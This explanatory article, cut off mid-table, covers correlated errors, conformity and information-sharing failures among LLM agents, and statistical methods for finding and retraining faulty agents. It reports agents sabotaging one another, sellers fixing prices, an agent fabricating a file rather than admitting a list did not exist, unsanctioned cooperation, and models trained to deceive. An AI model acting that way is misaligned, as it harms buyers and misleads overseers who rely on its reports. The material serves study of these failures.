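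Making requests more often is a reasonable tactic for a single agent, but it fails when every agent does it. This happened when Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

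Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and contexts and won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. That seems plausible, but Anthropic reports no comparable tests with people.

Letting agents communicate doesn't reliably make their work more varied. Anthropic asked a group of agents that could talk to each other to each create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. But 45 agents that shared a forum and had identical instructions to look for security flaws in software did learn to specialise in different types of flaw.

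Agents can also reach the same choice without exchanging messages. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market as competing sellers, each with the same costs and the aim of maximising its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without a direct channel still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. This helped the sellers but deprived buyers of the benefit of competition.

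Giving copies different instructions doesn't remove a tendency that they share. Anthropic told three copies of one model to convert the same program, each to a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon mistook one another's changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another. Copies can also share a helpful tendency to make peace. Of 120 runs with the recent Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

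### An error that passes from agent to agent

Suppose a company divides its invoice work among three agents. A planner decides on the steps, an executor carries them out, and a critic checks the result. Invoice 4 from the earlier example shows a total of 200, which already includes tax.

1. The planner writes, "Take the total and add 10% tax."
2. The executor adds 20 to 200 and reports 220.
3. The critic recalculates 10% of 200, gets 20, and approves the 220.

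The executor and the critic both did their jobs correctly. The critic compared the result with the plan, but nobody compared the plan with the invoice. Even if the company had asked the critic to check the plan, a critic with the same training as the planner might have approved it.

Reid and colleagues call this a cascading failure. They think it is more likely when agents pass on work as free text, because a wrong output then has more ways to look valid, and when agents lose track of the system's overall objective.

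Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how errors move through such a chain. He tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The planner's "plan" was only a first answer, which the executor saw before giving its own. The critic saw both answers. The planner's error rate ranged from 0.79% for Gemini on programming questions to 40.49% for GPT-4o on AGIEval, a set of questions from standardised exams.

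Barrak also reports how often executors and critics corrected wrong answers and changed right ones to wrong. He labels these rates as covering all the experiments, but they match the AGIEval results alone. The following table converts them to counts across 2,104 cases (eight combinations on 263 AGIEval questions).

| Agent | Wrong answers received | Corrected | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers passed on |
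|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | – | 377 |
| Executor | 377 | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 | 19 | 228 |

In Barrak's study, executors and critics each corrected about 27% of the wrong answers that reached them, and the chain as a whole reduced errors by 40%. Reid and colleagues cite the study as evidence that later agents correct "only a small fraction" of earlier errors, which is too strong a claim for these results. Still, the planner, executor and critic were all wrong in at least 198 of the 228 final errors.

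Barrak's method attributes all of those cases to the planner, but the planner didn't necessarily mislead the others. Some questions may have been so hard that each agent would have failed on its own. To tell these explanations apart, he would have needed to give the executor and critic the same questions and instructions without the earlier answers.

A simple formula shows what another agent would add. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong when they reach an agent, *r* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

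*e*(next) = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*h*

For Barrak's critics, *r* was about 27% and *h* about 1%. If further critics had the same rates, errors would fall from 10.8% towards a floor of *h*/(*r* + *h*), or about 3.7%. Even this is optimistic, because the errors that remain after two agents are probably the ones the agents share, and so the hardest for another agent to catch.

Copies of one model can correct some of their own errors. GPT-4o's first answers were wrong on about 40% of AGIEval questions, but after two more copies of GPT-4o had worked on them, only 23% of the final answers were wrong. With Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, 9% were wrong. Gemini alone was wrong on just under 8%, so the lower error rate may come more from Gemini's ability than from mixing models.

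Barrak attributes some large gains to structured handoffs, in which each agent has a clear role and passes on its answer in a fixed format. On the programming questions, a chain of three Claude agents answered 61% correctly without this structure and 98% with it. But the first agent's answers in the structured chains were already 96% correct before any handoff, so most of that gain must have come from something else, perhaps the wording of the instructions.

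Errors can also spread through shared files. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, in which AI agents share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. Claude created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list, and agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The four agents ran on models from different companies, so an error can spread this way without shared training.

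### The pull of the majority

Agents may also agree because they copy one another, even when neither option is correct. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia randomly gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary options. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of everyone else's choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree.

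Let *m* be the lead of the first option, which is the number of agents that favour it minus the number that favour the other, divided by the size of the group. If the group splits 60 to 40, *m* is 0.2. For nearly all of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent picked the first option closely followed the curve

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. At β = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin, and at very high values it always joins the majority. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

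The leading option's lead tends to shrink when β is below 1 and grow when β is above 1. If a group splits 60 to 40, for example, the next agent picks the leading option 55% of the time when β is 0.5 and 77% of the time when β is 3. At β = 1, the agent picks it almost exactly 60% of the time, so the lead stays about the same.

Complete agreement requires a stronger pull. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β), so a group of *N* agents has about *N*e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number is below one when β exceeds (ln *N*)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

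In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew, so beyond a certain size the agents were unlikely to agree. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the more capable ones generally followed the majority in larger groups, so current models may well do so too.

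A thousand agents can all agree on an option that none of them had any reason to prefer. The vote formulas in the earlier section assume that agents answer separately. If agents see each other's answers first, the final count may contain little more information than the first few answers.

Agents can also follow a majority that is plainly wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up study, not yet peer-reviewed, that adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. Models answered questions about simple images, such as which of two lines matched a third. They were always right when they answered alone, but began to give wrong answers when researchers told them other participants had chosen the wrong line. They conformed more when the prompt described the others as scientists or judges than when it described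 them as children or chatbots.

### Groups that settle against their members' own preference

Agents often prefer one option from the start. To allow for this, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a term *h* for the strength of the preference:

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. When the rest of the group is evenly split, an agent picks its preferred option 69% of the time. When everyone else supports the other option, it does so only 4% of the time. A large group that starts out entirely on the disfavoured side will therefore stay there, with about 94% of its members supporting that side at any moment. If *h* is 0.4, the preference is strong enough for the group to work its way back. In general, a group can get stuck on the disfavoured side if β is above 1 and the size of *h*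 is below

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

which is about 0.27 when β is 2. (The function artanh is the inverse of tanh.)

The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from energy policy to cats versus dogs. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck. The figure was about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. On one question about gender, groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly divided always settled on the same side, but nearly all groups that started with 90% of agents on the other side stayed there. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, Gemma's preference for renewables was strong enough that groups settled on that side from any starting point.

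The agents saw only a list of names and opinions, with no arguments and no reminder of their own earlier choice, so the experiment measures only the influence of how many agents hold each opinion. Many of the opinion pairs have no agreed right answer, so a group that settles against its members' individual preference has not necessarily made a mistake. However, tests of agents in isolation may not predict what they will support in a group.

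### How group size changes the outcome

Agents can develop a common preference without seeing the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two randomly drawn agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings but knows nothing about the rest of the group. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, then drew the choices from those probabilities.

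For one pair of words, a single GPT-4o agent initially preferred neither, but larger groups settled on the same word more often.

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on the more successful word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group such luck averages out, and a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides it instead. A company that tested three agents and then deployed a thousand might therefore expect an even chance of a result that is nearly certain.

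Flint and colleagues tested four models on eleven pairs of words and found that interaction could strengthen a preference, create one or reverse it. For one pair, a single Llama agent favoured one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other. The word a group settled on also depended on the model. Individual agents of all four models had almost the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the results don't show what a mixed group would do.

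These results seem to conflict with the finding that large groups struggle to agree, probably because the experiments were set up differently. In the majority-force experiments, each agent chose from a list of everyone's current choices, and its tendency to follow the majority weakened as the list grew. In the word game, each agent played with one partner at a time, remembered past meetings and earned points for matching. Adding agents can therefore make agreement harder or the result more predictable, depending on what each agent sees and what it gains by agreeing.

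Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what individual agents prefer and what the group settles on, so a group can be misaligned in their sense without departing from human values.

### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose four agents are choosing between two suppliers. All four know that supplier A is cheaper and closer, but only one knows that A is about to lose its licence. B is the better choice, but the group is likely to choose it only if that agent mentions the licence and the others give it enough weight. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task, and human groups often fail at it because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

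Anthropic gave groups of four Claude agents choices of this kind, such as whom to hire or which property to buy. The facts that all the agents knew supported the worse option, while individual members held the facts that showed the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 trials per model, most models' groups gave the better option a majority only 17% to 36% of the time. Mythos 5's groups did so about 85% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had trouble sharing and using the information, not understanding it.

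Most models' groups did worse than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time. More votes would not have helped, because each agent had mostly the same evidence as the others. This kind of false agreement can arise even if every agent reasons well from what it knows, and it could also arise among agents with different training.

Making agents more willing to trust a lone voice would solve this problem but make them easier to mislead. In a separate test, Anthropic gave one agent overlapping reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied, and did not warn it that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62% in a task about choosing routes, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Changing how much an agent trusts everyone can't solve both problems, because it has to distinguish the one colleague who knows about the licence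 from one who is lying.

### Behaviour that spreads through messages

Agents may pick up ways of behaving from one another as well as facts and opinions. In an example with invented numbers, each affected agent messages 20 others. If 4% of them adopt the behaviour, each case leads to an average of 0.8 new ones and the spread dies out. If 6% adopt it, the average is 1.2 and the spread grows until there are no more agents to affect. Copies of one model in similar contexts are probably about equally receptive, so a message that influences one of them may influence most.

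The evidence so far does not settle how serious this is. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson writes that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas and behaviour spread between agents and found the risk easy to mitigate at present. He adds that this may be partly because the messages that would spread in a real group are hard to simulate. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied spread through subliminal associations, in which messages influence agents in ways their plain meaning does not reveal. Anderson considers this kind of spread much harder to filter or monitor.

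Training can make agents more receptive to one another. According to Anderson, OpenAI traced unsanctioned cooperation among its agents in July 2026 partly to a habit of deferring to other agents, which training had reinforced.

Anderson also describes how bad behaviour can appear in many agents without any messages between them. The agents may read the same website or work in the same code repository, and something in it may trigger the behaviour in all of them. Because each agent reacts separately, blocking messages between them would not stop the behaviour, though an observer might conclude that it had spread from agent to agent.

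## How an outlier is identified

The agent that disagrees with the rest is the easiest to find, but it isn't always the one at fault. Several statistical methods estimate which agents are reliable without an answer key. Each relies on an assumption about how agents go wrong, and a fault from shared training can violate that assumption.

Suppose a company asks five agents whether each of 100 invoice totals already includes tax. Agents A, B and C share a fault from training and get the same ten wrong. D and E learnt bookkeeping from other material and get all 100 right. The company sees the answers but doesn't know which are correct.

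| Questions | A, B and C | D and E | What the company sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Right | Right | All five agree |
| 10 | Wrong | Right | Three against two |

### Distance from the majority

The simplest method needs only the agents' answers and assumes that the majority is right. The company finds the most common answer to each question, then counts how often each agent gives a different one. The agents that do so most often are the outliers.

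In the example, D and E each depart from the majority ten times, while A, B and C never do, so the method flags the two correct agents instead of the three faulty ones. If the company instead compared each agent with every other agent, D and E would still rank as the larger outliers. They would differ from the others in 7.5% of comparisons, and A, B and C in 5%.

When answers lie on a scale, it helps to measure how far apart they are as well as how often they differ, because counting differences alone would treat a one-point difference like a complete reversal. Jordanova (2026) had five leading models rate 1,000 claims from a fact-checking platform on a five-point scale from true to false. The models did not reach a consensus on 63% of the claims that all five rated, but their verdicts differed by two or more points on only 23%.

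Some systems use such departures to weight each agent's opinion. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) describes a network that adjusts its trust in each evaluator model according to how far its scores deviate. If the company did this, D and E would lose influence each time they were right and the other three were wrong.

### Estimating error rates and answers together

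A majority vote gives a careless agent as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed an alternative for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may be unknown. Applied to agents, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct.
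2. Compare each agent's answers with these and estimate its error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each possible answer is, giving more weight to agents that seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

The results are a probability for each possible answer to each question and a table of error rates for each agent. Step 3 uses the formula

*P*(*c* is correct) ∝ *p*(*c*) × *e*₁(*c*, *y*₁) × *e*₂(*c*, *y*₂) × …

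where ∝ means "is proportional to", *p*(*c*) is how common the answer *c* is overall, and *e*₁(*c*, *y*₁) is the probability that agent 1 would give its actual answer *y*₁ if *c* were correct.

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common. An agent with a 2% error rate answers "yes", and two agents with 30% error rates answer "no". The odds in favour of "yes" are (0.98/0.02) × (0.3/0.7)², or 9 to 1, so the more accurate agent outweighs the other two.

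*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the agents' errors are independent given the correct answer. The errors of A, B and C are not. Starting from the majority answers, the method estimates an error rate of 10% for D and E and zero for A, B and C. Even if the company raised the zero to 1%, the calculated odds in favour of the wrong answer on each disputed question would be (0.99/0.01)³ × (0.1/0.9)², or about 12,000 to 1.

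A better starting guess would not solve the problem, because the true explanation requires 30 errors, ten each from A, B and C, while the false one requires only 20. If every error were independent, the company's data would be more than 100 trillion times as probable under the false explanation as under the true one.

Torrance (1994) described this pattern in a thesis on evaluating medical tests. When some observers make dependent errors, methods of this kind usually underestimate those observers' error rates and overestimate the error rates of any independent observers in the group. According to Torrance, the danger is greatest when a disease is rare and false positives are common, as in much medical screening.

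The method is more useful when the unreliable agents err at random. *WISE* (2025) applies a version of it to debates between models, giving less weight to agents that behave randomly and more to those that consistently agree with the majority. The method was one of the weighting schemes that did little to help Kohli's panel of nine models, whose errors were strongly correlated.

Dawid and Skene's method also needs many scenarios, because on a five-point scale each agent's error table has 25 entries to estimate. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) proposes a model with only five parameters per agent, one for how closely its scores track an item's quality and four for how it uses the scale. Ahn compared the two methods on news summaries scored by five models. On all 1,600 summaries, the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings was 0.556 for Ahn's method and 0.555 for Dawid and Skene's.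 On sets of 50 summaries, it was 0.550 for Ahn's method, 0.529 for Dawid and Skene's, and 0.526 for a plain average. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) also found Dawid and Skene's method highly unstable on its benchmark.

Ahn's method still assumes that judges' errors are independent once an item's quality is given. In one test, Ahn added as many as eight judges that gave random ratings, and the method performed well. But random judges don't agree with one another, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when several judges share a fault.

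### Comparing updates during joint training

When several computers or organisations train one model together, each uses its own data to compute an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's weights, and a central server combines the updates. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that if the server averages the updates, a single faulty member can force any result.

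Their alternative, Krum, assumes that at most *f* of the *n* members are faulty and that the others' updates resemble one another. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. It then applies the update with the lowest total and ignores the rest. (Computer scientists call arbitrary failures "Byzantine", and Krum was a Bulgarian ruler who fought the Byzantine Empire.)

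In this invented example, each update is a single number. With five members and at most one faulty, the score uses the two nearest neighbours.

| Member | Update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | 4,753 |

Krum picks 1.0, whereas the average would be 10.86. It scores each update using only its nearest neighbours. If the score included every update, two faulty members could cheat it together. One could send an extreme update that pulls the average away from the honest members, and the other could send an update close to the new average, which would then have the lowest score and be picked.

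Krum's guarantee requires *n* to be at least 2*f* + 3, so a group of five can contain only one faulty member. Suppose three members share a fault and all send 3.0, while the other two send 1.0 and 1.1. Each faulty update has two identical neighbours and therefore a score of zero, so Krum picks one of them. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that tolerates any number of faulty members below half, which is the theoretical limit, but three out of five is more than half.

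Krum can fail even when the number of faulty members is within its limit. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves this for attackers who know the honest members' updates. The attackers all send the same small update, which points opposite to the honest average. Because their updates are identical, the distances between them are zero, which helps give them low scores. Under certain conditions, Krum picks one of these updates and moves the model the wrong way.

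Uneven data can make an honest member look faulty. Blanchard and colleagues assume that all honest members draw their data from the same source. If most hospitals in a joint project treat adults and one treats children, the children's hospital may send unusual updates that Krum never picks, so the model learns little about children.

The guarantee also weakens as the honest members' data, and therefore their updates, differ more. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that, for a slightly modified Krum, the squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average is at most 6(1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*)) times the variance of the honest updates. With five members (*n* = 5) and one faulty (*f* = 1), the multiplier is 8.

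### Rewarding answers that help to predict others

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict what another participant will answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of agent B's answer, then estimates it again after reading agent A's answer. A's reward is

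ln *P*(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln *P*(B's answer)

If A's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, A's score rises by 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, A's score falls by 0.69. A program repeats this calculation for every pair of agents and ranks the agents by their total scores.

The main theorem assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely. Under this assumption, a participant cannot expect to gain by lying while the rest are honest. Qiu and colleagues also proved an approximate version for participants with different beliefs, if the group is large and diverse enough.

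An honest agent can still be wrong, as A, B and C are when they sincerely report errors they learnt in training. Suppose the expert initially gives "yes" and "no" equal probability and, after seeing one agent's answer, expects any other agent to give the same answer with 80% probability. On each disputed question, A, B and C then each score a total of −0.89 across comparisons with the other four agents, while D and E each score −2.28. The faulty agents score higher because each has two others that agree with it, while D and E each have only one.

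Longer answers might help D and E. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. Their method scores the models' written reasoning as well as their conclusions. They tested it on 37,079 questions, using models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In one experiment, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it using peer-prediction scores from a 135-million-parameter expert. The retraining restored most of the accuracy the model had lost.

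Small experts were often better than large ones at detecting deception. A model that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times larger than the expert. The proposed explanation is that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the other participants' answers, and misleading answers hurt its predictions more.

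The results depended on which models took part. A 360-million-parameter expert gave the honest copy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model a higher score than the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. When a three-billion-parameter Qwen expert scored the two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the honest copy scored higher on only 44% of questions, which is worse than chance. Larger experts' scores could also be a poorer guide to whether answers were correct. The correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter one.

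A deceptive majority could also outscore the honest participants. In groups of four, a seven-billion-parameter expert scored deceptive participants lower than honest ones when only one was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A much smaller expert still scored honest participants higher when half the group was deceptive, and gave mixed results when three of the four were. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers, so even peer prediction benefits from some outside checks.

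### Looking for an informed minority

Another method, called Surprisingly Popular voting, is designed to find cases where a minority knows better. Each participant answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than participants predicted on average.

The method works if the informed minority knows that most others will make the mistake. Suppose A, B and C each predict that only 5% of agents will give D and E's answer. If D and E know about the common mistake and predict 40%, the average prediction is 19%. Their answer gets 40% of the votes, which is more than predicted, so the method selects it. If D and E expect nearly everyone to agree with them and predict 95%, the average prediction is 41%. Their answer then gets fewer votes than predicted, so the method selects the wrong answer.

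*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this and four other voting rules on commonsense, factual, expert-level and forecasting questions, using five open models and up to 125 votes per question. No rule consistently beat a single answer. The models were better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was correct. Weighting votes by the models' stated confidence didn't help.

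On 35 very hard yes-or-no questions, the opposite of the Surprisingly Popular answer was right 80% of the time. The models got most of these questions wrong, so reversing almost any popular answer would have done well. The result therefore probably doesn't mean that the models had hidden knowledge.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no correct answer, but some pairs of models had a kappa as high as 0.35. Kappa allows for a general preference for one letter, so these models must have responded to particular strings in similar ways, which shared knowledge can't explain.

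Voting can still work when models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that the most common answer from a panel of separately trained models can be better than the one selected using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. It attributes this to the models' errors being only weakly correlated. A company can't confirm that its own agents' errors are weakly correlated just by counting how often the agents agree.

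### How a few verified answers reverse the verdict

The company could check some of the ten disputed questions against the supplier's ledger. Suppose it picks three at random and the ledger supports D and E each time. If the majority were right on at least half of the ten questions, this would happen at most one time in twelve. If it picked five and the ledger supported D and E on all of them, the figure would be at most one in 252. The company now has good reason to suspect A, B and C, and to count D and E's deviations in their favour.

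It is better for the company to treat the disputed questions as a separate group and rely on the checks than just to enter three verified answers into Dawid and Skene's method and run it again. The method would still favour the majority on the other seven disputed questions, at odds of about 180 to 1, because it would estimate that A, B and C each get about 3% of questions wrong and would treat their errors as independent.

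For the same reason, the company can't use these checks to estimate how accurate the agents are overall. A, B and C failed all three, yet they answer 90% of the questions correctly. To do that, it would also have to check some of the unanimous answers, then weight the results by how common each kind of question is.

Disputed questions are the best ones to check first, because each check will find at least one wrong answer. Five checks chosen at random from all 100 questions would miss every disputed one 58% of the time. But checking only disputed questions would miss any error that all five agents share. The entropy of the votes can't be used to choose which unanimous answers to check, because it is zero for all of them.

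Finding unanimous errors through random checks can take a lot of work. If 2% of unanimous answers were wrong, the company would need to check about 150 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Past errors can narrow the search. In Kohli's test with pairs of sentences, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. About half of the wrong labels on these pairs were "contradiction", although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of pairs overall. A tester who knew this could start with unanimous verdicts of "contradiction". Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest another way to choose which answers to check. If models predict that nearly everyone will agree on an answer, that could be a reason to look it up.

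The verified answers must come from a source that doesn't share the fault. A ledger filled in by agent A would be useless, and one filled in by another model is only a partial substitute for one kept by people. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, statistical correction can reduce the number of verified answers needed by at most half.

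### What to do about a flagged agent

A flagged deviation is reason to investigate the agent, but not yet to correct it. The company can rerun the question in a fresh context to see whether the answer was due to chance, and check that the agent had the same instructions and documents as the others. If the agent still differs, the company can compare the reasons on each side and check the disputed point against an outside source.

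The inquiry may find a fault, an unclear rule or a defensible choice, such as some models' refusal to write a letter from a user's late father in the study of model specifications. It may also find that the agent knew something the others didn't, like the members of Anthropic's four-agent groups who held decisive facts but failed to change the vote. If the company skipped the inquiry and retrained D and E to match the majority, all five agents would get the same ten questions wrong, with no disagreement left to reveal the error.

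## How an outlier is corrected by retraining

Suppose one of five bookkeeping agents adds 10% tax to totals that already include it. The other four don't, and the supplier's own ledger shows that the four are right. The company now has a confirmed fault and not just a disagreement, so it can ask for the agent's model to be retrained. A careful correction has six steps:

1. Reproduce the fault by running the same invoices again in fresh contexts.
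2. Find the cause, which may lie in the instructions, the training examples or the grader.
3. Choose a target, which is how the agent should behave afterwards.
4. Retrain the model.
5. Test for relapse (the return of the fault) and for side effects, using cases that played no part in the retraining.
6. Release the new version, starting with a few copies.

### Reproducing the fault and finding its cause

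An occasional fault is easy to miss. If the agent adds the extra tax in 6% of runs, a test of twenty runs has a 29% chance of showing nothing wrong, and a test of fifty runs has a 5% chance. The company also needs to know the rate before retraining, because a clean test afterwards is weak evidence that retraining worked if the same test would often have been clean before.

The right fix depends on the cause. If the company can remove the fault by deleting a sentence from the prompt, it doesn't need to retrain the model. If the grader rewarded the extra tax, other models trained with that grader may have the same fault, and retraining one agent won't fix the others.

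Even a developer may not find a clear cause, as when Anthropic could not identify a single one after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic had seen less of what it calls biased reasoning in its more recent models, and suspected that new training environments were responsible for the decline. It had found no signs of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a deliberate setup error that makes it impossible to solve within the permitted limits.

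### Examples, rewards, curriculum or an instruction

The developer can change several things, and each has its own weakness.

| Change | In the tax example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Replace the worked invoices that add tax twice | Nobody can find the bad examples or supply correct ones |
| Reward | Make the grader compare totals with the ledger | The model never produces a correct total for the grader to reward |
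| Curriculum | Give the model more practice on invoices that include tax | The answers or the grader for those invoices are still wrong |
| Instruction | Add "Check whether the total includes tax" to the prompt | Another product runs the same model without the instruction |

An instruction like OpenAI's goblin instruction is a good temporary measure because it is quick to add and easy to remove, but it does not change the weights. The company should remove it when testing the retrained model, because otherwise the instruction may hide a fault that is still in the weights.

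Changing the weights takes longer and can affect behaviour unrelated to invoices, but it applies the correction to every product that uses the model.

### An outside standard or the other agents' answers

The target for retraining can come from an independent standard, such as the ledger, or from what the other agents answer. Using the other agents is cheaper, and it works when they are right. An identity published by Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby in 1995 shows what it can cost when they are not. It applies when agents give numbers and the group's answer is their average:

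(group answer − truth)² = average of (agent's answer − truth)² − average of (agent's answer − group answer)²

The group's squared error equals the agents' mean squared error minus the spread of their answers. Each agent's error is the sum of two differences, one between its answer and the group answer and one between the group answer and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over the agents, the cross term disappears because differences from an average always add up to zero.

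Suppose the truth is 10 and three agents answer 11, 12 and 16. Their average is 13. The developer then retrains all three to answer 13.

| | Answers | Mean individual error (squared) | Spread | Group's error (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 11, 12, 16 | 13.67 | 4.67 | 9 |
| After | 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

After retraining, the group's average answer is exactly as wrong as before, but the agents no longer disagree, so nothing prompts anyone to check it. The best agent's squared error has risen from 1 to 9, although the mean squared error across the agents has fallen. That would help a company that sends each invoice to one agent picked at random, but not one that averages all three answers.

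A developer might instead retrain only the outlier, moving it from 16 to 11.5, the average of the other two. The group's squared error then falls from 9 to 2.25. But if the truth had been 16, the same retraining would have raised the error from 9 to 20.25 and removed the only correct answer. The developer can tell these cases apart from the ledger, but not from the agents' answers, which are the same in both.

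### Training towards the majority answer

Developers already train models on consensus, mainly for questions that lack an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and a program takes the most common answer as the label. The program then scores 32 of the attempts, giving each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

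The method raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its accuracy on graduate-level science questions slipped from 29.1% to 27.7%. After training, a single answer from the model was more accurate on average than a majority vote among the original model's answers. On one set of maths problems, the method did almost as well as training with the true answers.

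This is surprising because only 37% of the AIME labels were correct at the start. Yet 92% of the rewards were correct, thanks to what Zuo and colleagues call a "Lucky Hit". A wrong attempt correctly gets no reward if it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of all its attempts.

The invoices from earlier show when this luck runs out. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two invoices.

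| Invoice | Correct total | Attempts | Label | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | Two give 57, one gives 75, seven give other totals | 57 | 7 of 10 |
| 4 | 200 | Nine give 220, one gives 200 | 220 | 0 of 10 |

On invoice 3, the program correctly gives no reward to the seven scattered mistakes, but the only attempts it does reward are the two that gave 57. On invoice 4, it rewards every wrong attempt and gives nothing to the only right one. A high share of correct rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that training pushes the model towards the truth.

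Repeated training can strengthen a wrong majority answer. As a simplified example, suppose that 60% of a model's attempts give 220, 40% give the correct answer of 200, and each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer.

| Round | Wrong (220) | Correct (200) | Chance that two attempts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
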